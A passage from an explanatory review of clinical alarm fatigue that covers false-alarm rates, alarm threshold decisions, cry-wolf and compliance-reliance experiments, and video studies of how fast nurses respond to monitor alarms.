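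This dependence limits how much checking again helps. Suppose the monitors in the invented example sounded only after two abnormal checks in a row, and that emergencies last long enough to appear in both. If errors were independent, the chance of two in a row would be 1 per cent of 1 per cent. The unit would have about three false alarms a day, and more than half of its alarms would be true. But if an error has a 50 per cent chance of lasting into the next minute, the unit would have about 144 false alarms a day, and fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms would be true. A second reading helps most when it comes from a different sensor or is taken after the disturbance has had time to pass.

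### When should an alarm sound?

A low PPV does not in itself mean that someone set the alarm badly. Suppose the monitor could estimate the probability p that a patient is in danger. If it sounds, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false), where C(false) is the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of a missed emergency. Sounding the alarm is therefore cheaper when

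p > C(false) ÷ [C(false) + C(miss)]

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should sound an alarm once the chance of an emergency reaches 1 per cent, even though alarms at that threshold will be false 99 times out of 100. In the invented unit, nurses would answer about 73 false alarms for each emergency caught. If each takes a minute, that is a little over an hour of work, and few people would refuse to spend it on a patient whose heart may have stopped.

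Ordinary monitors don't estimate p. They compare a reading with a limit, so whoever sets the limit has to judge what a given reading implies. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues) uses a version of the rule from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions. The rule multiplies the odds against an emergency by the ratio of C(false) to C(miss). In the invented unit, the odds against an emergency are about 7,200 to 1. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound only for readings at least 73 times as likely in an emergency as in a harmless moment. If the two errors were equally bad, the figure would be about 7,200.

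A low threshold here means that the alarm sounds on weak evidence, even though its numerical setting may be high. For example, an oxygen alarm set at 92 per cent sounds on weaker evidence than one set at 88.

### Why the limits stay sensitive

Manufacturers have good reason to worry more about missed events than about false alarms. If a monitor fails to sound an alarm while a patient dies, the time is recorded and the manufacturer may be sued. A false alarm takes a minute from a nurse whom the manufacturer does not employ, and usually nobody records it. Bitan and colleagues list concern over legal liability and the wish for high performance among the historical motives for highly sensitive alarms. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers purposely choose settings with low specificity and accept many false positives.

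Hospitals can change these settings but often don't. According to *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, intensive care staff commonly leave limits at the manufacturer's presets or carry them over from the previous shift. They adjust them mainly after a complication, a change in how ill the patient is, or an admission. Regulations in most medical settings also require the alarms to be on, as Bitan and colleagues point out, so a hospital may not be free to turn off an alarm it considers useless.

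Nurses, by contrast, hear many false alarms and rarely see a missed emergency. In the invented unit, a nurse with two patients would hear about 14 false alarms in a 12-hour shift and meet a real emergency once in five shifts. Because the monitor misses one emergency in a hundred, she would work about 500 shifts, or several years, for each miss. She therefore has plenty of evidence that the limits are too sensitive but almost none about what would happen if she relaxed them. In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) identify two such obstacles to choosing a good setting: users react strongly to false positives, and they have difficulty collecting the information they need.

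Botzer and colleagues tested how well 72 engineering students set the threshold of an alert for faulty products when they knew how common faults were and how many points they would lose for each error. When a false alarm carried a larger penalty than a miss, the best threshold rose by 1.7 units on the experiment's scale, but the students raised theirs by less than 0.5. They adjusted better to how common faults were, provided the screen showed what share of the alerts would be true (the PPV) at each setting. Students who instead saw the alert's sensitivity and false positive rate adjusted much less. Technical documents usually give these two figures, so users have to work out the PPV themselves.

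### When false alarms change the response

The threshold formula assumes that someone acts on every alarm, however many were false before it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) drops that assumption. In its opening example, based on the fable, six villagers lose about $60 in wages when they leave work for an hour, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 10 per cent, even though as many as 90 per cent of his warnings might then be false, but the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

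Roulston and Smith then model the share of people who respond as the warning threshold raised to a power, which reflects how strongly false alarms put people off. If the power is zero, everyone always responds and the usual threshold is best. If the power is 0.2 and responding costs 1 per cent of the possible loss, the usual threshold of 1 per cent would leave only 40 per cent of people responding, while a threshold of 30 per cent would raise this to 79 per cent. If forecasts of every probability are about equally common, the higher threshold halves the total expected cost, although it gives no warning of many real events. The model may also explain why the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather only at a probability of 60 per cent, which looks far too high by the usual formula.

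A less sensitive monitor can be safer if it gives fewer false alarms. Suppose one monitor detects 99 per cent of emergencies, but has so many false alarms that nurses respond in time to only 60 per cent of its alarms. Another detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and nurses respond in time to 95 per cent of its alarms. Patients would get timely help in 59 per cent of emergencies with the first monitor and 86 per cent with the second.

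These response figures are invented. Roulston and Smith also assumed theirs, and they call the real relationship poorly understood. Their model is less encouraging for hospitals when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Raising the threshold then saves less than 5 per cent, because few forecasts are certain enough to pass it. A monitor that cannot distinguish a baby's kicking from a fall in oxygen has this problem at any setting. A stricter limit would cause fewer false alarms but more missed events, and only better information about the patient would reduce both.

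### What warnings will people pay for?

People buying a warning system have to weigh its false alarms before they have used it. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, tested how well people do this with 207 subjects, mostly students, at the University of Arkansas. Each subject had $25 and would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. Subjects knew the chance of a black ball (10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent) and could bid up to $5 for a hint about the colour.

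The hint came from a "gremlin" that the computer picked at random from a group. Some gremlins were honest, some always said "black" and some always said "white". Subjects saw how many of each kind the group contained, so they could work out how often the hint would be wrong in either direction.

When the chance of a black ball is 10 per cent, a perfect hint is worth $1.50 to a subject who cares only about the average result. Without a hint, the subject does best to go unprotected, losing $2 on average. A perfect hint lets the subject buy protection only the one time in ten it is needed, at an average cost of 50 cents. If one in five of the gremlins giving the hints always says "black", the subject buys protection 28 per cent of the time and the hint is worth only 60 cents. If half of them always say "black", the hint is worth nothing, because buying protection at every "black" would cost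 more than the losses it prevents.

On average, subjects bid close to these values, but when the chance of loss was 10 or 20 per cent, they bid about 61 cents too much for hints whose only errors were false warnings. At a 10 per cent chance of loss, an extra percentage point of false warnings should lower a bid three times as much as an extra point of misses, because harmless draws are nine times as common as harmful ones. At 50 per cent, misses should matter three times as much as false warnings. Subjects instead lowered their bids about equally for both kinds of error, whatever the chance of loss.

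Neither attitudes to risk nor poor calculation of probabilities fully explained the pattern. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many subjects treated both errors as general unreliability. Of the 206 subjects who explained how they decided whether to buy protection, 70 mentioned the presence or share of dishonest gremlins. Other choices fit this account. If a group contains only honest gremlins and ones that always say "black", a hint of "white" must be true. Yet 28 per cent of subjects bought protection after hearing "white" from such a group, compared with 5 per cent when all the gremlins were honest.

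The 61 cents are a poor guide to how much a hospital would overpay, because dangers in this game were hundreds of times more common than emergencies in the invented unit, and nobody's life was at stake. The direction of the error is more informative, since it favours oversensitive warnings of unlikely events, as liability does. Ugarov and colleagues suggest that people may choose such a warning and later ignore it, just as someone might buy a smoke alarm and stop heeding it after a year of false alarms. Their experiment could not test this, because subjects decided how to act on hints in only six rounds.

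## Why do people slow down when a warning is usually wrong?

People often respond less to a warning after earlier ones have proved false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, called it the false alarm effect and studied it largely through people's fear. In the basic experiment, the researcher announces a threat, cancels it, and later announces a similar one. If the cancellation has damaged the warning's credibility, people should be less afraid the second time. In later experiments, Breznitz gave people ways to protect themselves and tried to restore lost credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms.

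Experiments on fear are only indirect evidence about alarm fatigue, because a nurse can respond quickly to an alarm without feeling afraid. Most later experiments instead measure whether people respond to an alarm, how quickly they respond, and how well they do their other work in the meantime.

### How often and how fast people respond

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. For about 90 per cent of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The rest responded to either all of the alarms or none.

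Matching, or answering alarms at the rate at which they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose three alarms in four are true, and answering a true alarm is as valuable as ignoring a false one. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75 per cent of the time, but someone who answers a random 75 per cent of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). If one alarm in four is true, matching leaves three out of four true alarms unanswered.

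The experiment gives no reason to expect that intensive care nurses would ignore 99 per cent of emergencies if only 1 per cent of alarms were true, as they would if they matched their response rate exactly to the share of true alarms. Its least reliable alarms were still true a quarter of the time, and nobody's life depended on them.

Drivers behave similarly at railway crossings, even though the law generally requires them to stop. Gil, Multer and Yeh (2009), in *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings*, showed eight people images of crossings with the gate down and the red light on. The share of warnings that meant a train was coming varied in eight steps from 23 to 97 per cent, and a screen showed after each decision whether it had been correct. People stopped less often when the warnings were less reliable, and again how often they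 stopped roughly matched the share of warnings that were true. A second experiment, which included a driving simulator, supported the same conclusion.

Getty and colleagues measured how fast people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Participants earned bonuses or paid penalties for both tracking accuracy and response speed. Responses were fast when most warnings were true, and most were slow when few warnings were true. At middling to low reliability, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow, so an average would be misleading because it would describe a moderately slow response that hardly ever occurred.

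The effect can also appear when the simulated stakes are high. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, pilots in simulated combat reacted more slowly to missile warnings as the false alarm rate rose, and more missiles hit their aircraft. The slowdown seemed to level off at higher rates. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* suggests that a single false alarm may be enough to slow people down. Drivers whose first two warnings of an approaching emergency vehicle were true moved over faster the third time than drivers who had received one or two false warnings. Whether drivers had received one false warning or two made no difference.

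Some experiments found that false alarms had little or no effect on how people respond to warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who watched for hazards in road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether or not they were reliable. The article also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. For weather warnings, the cry-wolf effect is still in dispute. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) describes an experiment in which false alarms had only a small effect, and the researchers found no evidence that reducing them would increase compliance. It also cites a finding that the actual share of false weather alarms does not predict the share that people perceive. That may explain some of the weak results, since people can't be put off by false alarms they didn't notice or didn't consider false.

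### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system's silence is also informative, because it suggests that nothing is wrong. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed that people may trust a system's warnings and its silence to different degrees. Compliance means acting when the system warns, and reliance means feeling safe to do other things when it is silent.

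In theory, compliance should depend only on the PPV, the share of alarms that are true, and reliance only on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent moments in which nothing is wrong. These values can differ widely. In the invented 20-bed unit, only 1.4 per cent of alarms are true, but nothing is wrong in more than 99.999 per cent of silent checks. A reasonable nurse there would doubt each alarm and still feel free to get on with other work when none was sounding.

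In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. They divided 32 students into four groups. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting target while watching a gauge deliberately made hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three groups also had a spoken alarm, and knew in advance whether it would make errors and of which kind.

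| Group | Record of the alarm | Average time to report a failure | Average time when the alarm was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | None | 0.82 s | None |
| Perfect alarm | Caught all 40 failures, no false alarms | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Alarm prone to false alarms | Caught all 40 failures, 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Alarm prone to misses | Caught 8 failures, missed 32, no false alarms | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

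After a true alarm, the students with many false alarms took four times as long to respond as those with the perfect alarm. They agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms but only 35 per cent of the false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge before responding. The checking took more time than the alarm saved, so they were slower than the students who had no alarm. They were also less accurate, although their alarm never missed a failure.

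False alarms also reduced reliance, the students' trust that silence meant nothing had failed. This group's alarm caught every failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet even before any alarm or failure in a trial, they tracked the target worse than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced only reliance. Students whose alarm missed four out of five failures still trusted it when it sounded, and responded as fast as those with the perfect alarm.

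Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why false alarms might make people distrust a system even when no alarm is sounding. Frequent alarms are distracting. People also notice a false alarm at once but may not notice when the system misses a problem, so false alarms may do more to convince them that the whole system is unreliable. People may also check the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm.

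*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports a result that counts against the idea that false alarms are simply easier to notice. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3. Before each image, they saw either a red cue indicating that the digit was there or a green cue indicating that it was not. After each answer they learned whether they had been right, so a wrong green cue was as easy to notice as a wrong red one.

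The researchers first measured how readily students reported the digit without any cues. They defined compliance as how much more readily students reported it after a red cue, and reliance as how much less readily they reported it after a green cue. Students complied with red cues to the same degree whether 75 or 95 per cent of green cues were right. But when only 75 per cent of red cues were right, green cues had no detectable influence, even though 90 per cent of them were right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them unwilling to rely on the absence of an alarm.

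A nurse who lost reliance on a monitor would keep glancing at the screen even when no alarm was sounding. This is safer for the monitored patient than ignoring alarms, but it takes attention away from other work, and a monitor is supposed to make such glances unnecessary.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues, including Wickens, concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007) points the other way. Student pilots steered with a joystick while a small display showed nearby aircraft, and an alert warned them if another aircraft was likely to come within three miles. Twelve pilots used an alert that made as many false alarms as misses, and another twelve used one that made four times as many false alarms as misses.

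The pilots with more false alarms were better at distinguishing real conflicts from harmless traffic, scoring 3.38 on a standard measure against 1.89 for the others, and they steered more accurately. Their responses were no slower overall, although they were slower when steering was easy. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why these pilots judged traffic so much more accurately. They suggest that pilots who took longer to turn to the traffic display saw more of how the situation was developing, and so judged it better. The comparison is between two separate experiments with different pilots, and the alert in the second experiment was slightly better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic.

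The two results disagree less than they seem to, because the alarms were so different. The pilots' first alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and was right 78 per cent of the time when it sounded. The second missed 4 and was right just over 70 per cent of the time, so it missed far fewer conflicts with a slightly lower PPV. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the alarm prone to false alerts sounded on 32 of 40 harmless trials, and only 56 per cent of its alerts were true. The alternative missed most failures but was always right when it sounded.

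A moderate number of extra false alarms can therefore be worth accepting to reduce misses, as long as most alarms remain true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems where fewer than half of the alarms are true. The share of true alarms from hospital monitors is usually far below half, so neither experiment covers them directly. If the harm from false alarms keeps growing as PPV falls, the finding of Dixon and colleagues is more relevant.

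### Four explanations

People may respond slowly because they no longer notice the alarm, no longer believe it, have judged that it can wait, or are too busy.

| Explanation | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory habituation | A familiar sound attracts less attention | Responses weaken with repetition even if every alarm is true, and recover when the sound changes |
| Learned distrust | People come to expect the device to be wrong | Responses weaken as the share of false alarms rises, and recover slowly after the device improves |
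| Rationing of effort | People judge that the alarm is probably not worth an interruption | Responses depend on the chance of danger, its seriousness and the task at hand, and people with nothing else to do still respond at once |
| Overload | People are occupied with other alarms or tasks | Responses slow down when demands pile up, even if every alarm is true, and recover when the load falls |

*The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness* reports an experiment that helps separate habituation from distrust. Western Australian magpies heard eight alarm calls in a row. With no snake present, the share of time they spent on the lookout fell from 59 per cent after the first call to 9 per cent after the eighth. With a snake present, it fell from 72 to 56 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups heard eight calls, so repetition alone does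 not explain the steep decline without a snake. The result doesn't rule out habituation, though, because a magpie that can see a snake has reason to stay alert whatever it hears.

Habituation can't explain much of the results of the experiment by Dixon and colleagues either, because the students responded to nearly all the true alarms and so must have heard them. But they spent well under an hour with the alarm, while a nurse may hear the same tone for years. An experiment that short can't show how years of exposure affect a nurse's attention.

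Automation researchers seem to favour learned distrust as the explanation. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual sequence, in which users experience many false alarms, lose trust, and respond later or less often. A dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), likewise argues that trust links false alarms to lower compliance. The best evidence for distrust is probably the loss of reliance. Someone who merely calculated the odds would doubt the alarms of a device that never misses anything, but would trust its silence completely. The students did not fully trust its silence, which suggests that they distrusted the device as a whole.

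The experiment by Getty and colleagues supports the rationing explanation. Participants' strategies were close to the best possible, given the bonuses and penalties. When few warnings were true, responding slowly earned the most. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation that apparently covers the same 138 students as the later article, Bliss (1993) reports that the criticality of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also affected how often and how fast students responded. Rationing predicts both effects, but they were modest, and the share of true alarms seems to have mattered more.

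People also put in more effort when they believe more is at stake. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) had 72 students search blurred images with the help of cues. Students gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 2 points for a second look. Some were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

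Both versions used the same scoring, so a second look was worth taking only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. Yet the story made a large difference when the cues were prone to false alarms. Students given those cues took a second look more often than any other group in the cancer version, and less often than any other group in the tissue version. This fits the idea that people adjust their effort to the stakes, although here the stakes differed only in the story.

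Other results show that people are not very good at rationing their responses to warnings. The students in Meyer's experiment adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and went on responding to warnings that carried no information. These were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display that the students had to read anyway. Probability matching is not the best strategy either. In the search for the digit 3, students would have scored higher if they had obeyed the cues, even where a quarter of the red or green ones were wrong.

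Overload is hard to separate from the other explanations, because a system with more false alarms usually has more alarms in total. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms, the group with the perfect alarm heard 40, and the group with misses heard 8. The interruptions themselves may have caused some of the damage. The pilots whose alert sounded more often steered better, which suggests that more interruptions don't always do damage. But the pilots never had more than four aircraft on the screen, while a nurse may face several alarms at once.

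An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the number of alarms and the share of true ones independently. Suppose one group hears 20 alarms an hour and another hears 100, and half are true in both groups. If the second group is slower, distrust is an unlikely reason, because the alarms are equally reliable. Habituation or overload would be more likely. Researchers could tell these two apart by taking away the participants' other tasks, which should eliminate the delay if overload caused it but not if habituation did. They could distinguish distrust from rationing by telling participants that a much better alarm had replaced the old one. Participants who had been rationing effort would speed up at once, while those who had learned to distrust the alarm would speed up only after experiencing the improvement.

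These explanations can all apply to the same nurse, who could be habituated to one tone, distrustful of another and busy when a third sounds. The distinction matters in practice because a new sound would help only with habituation, and an extra nurse would help mainly with workload.

### When is it reasonable to wait?

Rationing is the only one of the four explanations under which a slow response can be the right decision. The formula for setting an alarm's threshold has a counterpart for the person who hears it. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, a nurse should go at once when

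p × (harm from delay) > cost of leaving the present task

If an alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being true, a nurse has reason to leave her current task only when the harm from delay would be more than twice the harm from leaving. If the chance is 1 per cent, the harm from delay has to be more than 100 times as great. When she is filling in a form, leaving does almost no harm, so even a 1 per cent chance that a patient's heart has stopped is ample reason to run. If she is in the middle of a procedure on another patient and the alarm is for a slightly fast heart rate, she should probably finish first.

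The relevant harm is the harm added by the delay, which may be much less than the harm of the event itself. A patient whose condition will worsen over several hours loses little if the nurse comes three minutes later. Waiting can also show whether an alarm will persist, since many, like those in the Kenyan newborn unit, stop within seconds.

Even a careful nurse can go wrong with this policy, for example by applying a single p to all alarms. In San Francisco, the alarm for ventricular fibrillation was true much more often than the other rhythm alarms. A nurse who assumed it was probably false, like the rest, would be late for the alarms that need an immediate response. To avoid this, she has to know which alarm is sounding, and on the Philadelphia ward the text message did not include that information.

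A clinician may also misjudge how likely an alarm is to be true because she has seen too few true ones. If one alarm in 100 is true and alarms are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 in a row will all be false. Someone who learned only from those 100 could easily conclude that the alarm is never true, and would then see no reason to interrupt her work for it, however serious the harm it warns of.

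A nurse who decides to wait should reconsider while the alarm continues. An alarm that is still sounding after a minute is less likely to come from a brief movement, so p, the probability that it is true, has risen, and each further minute of delay may do more harm than the one before. If she decides only once and then becomes absorbed in her work, a sensible delay of one minute can turn into ten.

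Finally, several people usually hear the same alarm. Each may correctly judge that a colleague could go with less disruption, and then nobody goes. Delay also mostly harms the patient whose alarm is sounding, while leaving burdens the nurse and the patient in front of her. She may give that burden more weight without noticing.

### When a more sensitive alarm helps fewer patients

A less sensitive monitor can help more patients than a more sensitive one if staff answer more of its alarms in time. The size of this advantage depends on how strongly false alarms discourage staff from responding. Probability matching is one possible model of this effect.

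Suppose that one monitor detects 90 per cent of emergencies, and 80 per cent of its alarms are true. Another detects 99 per cent, but only 40 per cent of its alarms are true. If staff matched their responses to the share of true alarms, as most of the students of Bliss and colleagues did, and could not tell which alarms were true, the results would be:

| | Emergencies detected | True alarms answered in time | Emergencies that receive timely help |
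|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive monitor | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| More sensitive monitor | 99% | 40% | 40% |

Staff would have to respond in time to at least 73 per cent of the more sensitive monitor's true alarms (72 ÷ 99) for it to match the less sensitive one. Even a fall in the response rate from 80 to 72 per cent would cancel out the whole gain in sensitivity.

These numbers are invented, and strict matching is a pessimistic assumption because staff can often check an alarm before responding. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study could also check, and they still acted on 93 per cent of the true alarms. At that rate, the more sensitive monitor would be much better, with 92 per cent of emergencies answered, if the time spent checking did no harm. Checking took about a second for a student with a gauge in view, but it can take minutes for a nurse at the other end of the corridor. Earlier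 research cited by Wiczorek and Meyer found that people who can check an unreliable alarm usually do so instead of ignoring it, so the ease of checking may determine which monitor is better.

### Missing rare targets

People searching images for something rare, such as a weapon in a luggage X-ray or a tumour in a screening scan, tend to miss a larger share of targets than when the same targets are common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Like the cry-wolf effect, it leads people to miss dangers that seldom occur, but it can happen without any alarms. Searchers decide when to stop looking and how suspicious something must be before it counts as a target. When nearly every image is harmless, they tend to stop sooner and demand stronger evidence.

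This explanation can't account for the experiments with false alarms. In the gauge experiment, failures occurred in half the trials for every group, and in the search for the digit 3, half the images contained it. The danger was equally common whether or not the alarms were reliable, so the differences between the groups must have come from the alarms' errors.

Both effects may occur at once in a hospital. After many false alarms, a nurse may arrive late. When she looks at the ECG, she may mistake a true ventricular tachycardia for a movement artifact, because the last thirty similar traces were artifacts. A monitor with fewer false alarms could help with both problems, since a larger share of the traces she checks would show a real emergency. It would help someone who watches the continuous signals at a central station less, because emergencies in those signals would be as rare as before.

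## Do nurses respond more slowly after many false alarms?

The evidence from hospitals is mixed. Researchers in Philadelphia found that nurses took longer to reach children whose monitors had recently sounded many needless alarms, but a larger study that accounted for workload found no such effect at the same hospital. Researchers elsewhere have timed different acts under different conditions, and few have been able to observe responses to real emergencies.

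### The Philadelphia videos

In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, using up to six small cameras in each room to capture the monitor, the child, and every door and window through which a nurse might look in. Twenty of the children were in intensive care, on a ventilator or on drugs to support the heart, and twenty were on a general ward. The equipment produced 5,070 alarms, of which 2,445 concerned the child's condition. Of those 2,445, 87.1 per cent of the alarms in intensive care and 99.0 per cent of the alarms on the ward were nonactionable.

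The researchers timed only alarms that began when no nurse or doctor was in the room, and only types that could signal a threat to life, such as a low oxygen reading. For each one, they counted the nonactionable alarms the same child had set off in the previous two hours. They then sorted the 647 alarms into three groups by that count.

| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Modelled response time (minutes) | Raw median (minutes) | Minutes until nurses had answered 90% |
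|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 15.6 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

The modelled times come from a statistical model that assumes response times follow a particular curve and estimates how much they lengthen with additional alarms. They rise steadily in both units, although the increase from the middle group to the top one could be due to chance. In intensive care, the raw medians rise even more steeply. On the ward, however, the group with the most alarms has the shortest raw median of the three. Its modelled time is still the longest because a quarter of its alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

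Those long waits may come from very few events. A nurse who enters the room ends the wait for every alarm that has sounded since she left, so if a child sets off fifteen alarms early in a 70-minute absence, the data contain fifteen response times of about an hour. Only about 14 of the 58 alarms in the top ward group went unanswered that long, and one or two absences could account for all of them. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 80 alarms to pick out the top 5 per cent of patients, or about two children in a sample of 40.

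### Does the delay come from the false alarms?

To test whether the three groups differed, the researchers compared alarms answered by the same nurse, so the result can't be due to slow nurses who happened to have patients with frequent alarms. But a nurse's workload and a child's condition can both change within an afternoon, and the study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for either.

When the researchers had alarm data in advance, they first approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter for alarms over the previous four hours. This is a sensible way to study heavy exposure, but it makes the number of alarms a poor guide to an ordinary day. All filming took place on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The nurses knew they were being filmed for a study of nonactionable alarms, and 4 of the 36 said this made them respond faster. Filming probably made responses faster than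 usual, but it is unlikely to explain why delays were longer after more alarms.

The researchers counted only the alarms from one child, not all the alarms the nurse had heard. A nurse typically had two to four patients, so she might also have heard a hundred alarms from other rooms. The study therefore measures what she had learned about a particular child more than her overall exposure to alarms. A nurse who waits after eighty harmless alarms from the same child may simply be rationing her effort.

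The videos also contain almost no information about the emergencies in which a slow response is most dangerous. Only five alarms for a critical heart rhythm, such as asystole, occurred in the 210 hours, one in intensive care and four on the ward, and none was valid. The study therefore can't show how quickly these nurses would have reached a child whose heart had stopped, or whether earlier false alarms would have delayed them.

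Bonafide and colleagues cite one other study that linked alarm exposure to response time, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013). It used time stamps from the system that relayed alarms to nurses on a unit for adults recovering from orthopaedic surgery. Nurses responded significantly more slowly to low-oxygen alarms from the quarter of patients who had the most of these alarms. The unit appears to be the surgical ward in the review by Paine and colleagues, where alarms were few and unusually often actionable. If so, frequent false alarms probably don't explain the slower responses.

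### A larger study at the same hospital

Bonafide led a second video study in Philadelphia between July 2014 and November 2015, this time only on a medical unit. It covered 38 nurses and 100 children over 551 hours, which gave enough data to analyze several influences on response time together. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the monitors produced 11,745 alarms, 50 of them actionable. The median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes, but it varied widely with the circumstances.

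| Circumstance | Faster (minutes) | Slower (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 | Any other: 10.4 |
| Nurse's assignment | One patient: 3.5 | More than two patients: 10.6 |
| Nurse's experience | Less than a year: 4.4 | A year or more: 8.8 |
| Child's medical team | Complex care service: 5.3 | Other: 11.1 |
| Earlier alarms | Some needed intervention: 5.5 | None did: 10.7 |
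| Family | Not in the room: 6.3 | In the room: 11.7 |

The number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The same measure had predicted delay in the 2015 study, so workload, or something else the researchers could not adjust for then, most likely produced at least part of that association. Reducing alarms does not necessarily speed up responses either. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that a hospital project cut alarms by more than 70 per cent without improving response times.

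The larger study doesn't fully refute the smaller one. It left out intensive care, where the raw response times in 2015 had risen most clearly. More importantly, both studies compared nurses who had heard more needless alarms with nurses who had heard fewer, but nearly all the alarms in either group were needless. In the laboratory, Getty and colleagues varied the share of warnings that were true and found slow responses when that share was low. On the Philadelphia unit, only 0.4 per cent of alarms were actionable. If so low a share slows nurses, it may have slowed them long before filming began, and another fifty needless alarms in an afternoon would change little. To detect that effect, researchers would need a comparable unit where most alarms were worth answering, and such units are hard to find.

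Nurses in their first year responded in half the time that the others took, perhaps because years of false alarms wear down a person's response. But experienced nurses may also be better at telling which alarms can wait, and new nurses may be more anxious about missing something. The study can't separate these explanations. Response times also grew a little with each hour of a shift, and the cause is just as unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reported this as nurses slowing down at the end of a long shift "when they suffer from chronic alarm fatigue", but being on their feet for eight or ten hours would be enough to explain it.

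Nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general, according to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The hospital concludes that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important.

That conclusion rests on 50 alarms at most, and the speed of the response may affect which alarms count as actionable. If a child's oxygen drops and the nurse arrives within a minute, she may turn up the oxygen, which makes the alarm actionable. If she arrives ten minutes later, the child may have recovered without help. The 2015 study reduces this problem by also counting alarms that should have led to treatment, but reviewers watching a video may not always recognise those alarms. Still, the definition is unlikely to explain all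 of a difference this large. A nurse who had stopped reacting to alarms would have been as late for the important ones as for the rest.

### Newborns in single rooms

The Dutch study *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) shows more directly how the patient's condition affects the response. The researchers observed ten premature infants for a total of 99 days in an intensive care unit with single rooms. A camera on each monitor photographed the door every five seconds. The researchers looked only at critical (red) alarms, which also went to the nurses' handheld devices, and counted a response if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds.

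A nurse was already in the room for a median of 34 per cent of an infant's alarms. For the others, a nurse arrived within 90 seconds 26 per cent of the time. The median response time of 55 seconds covers only these arrivals, so it can't be compared with the Philadelphia medians, which include much later ones.

The response rate for red alarms in intensive care was only 26 per cent, but most of these alarms were very short. Half of those for low oxygen ended within 10 seconds, and half of those for a slow heart rate within 6, before anyone could have walked down the corridor. Nurses were more likely to respond promptly to longer alarms, with the odds rising by about 15 per cent for every additional 20 seconds. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds were 47 per cent higher for slow-heart-rate alarms and 65 per cent lower for ventilator alarms.

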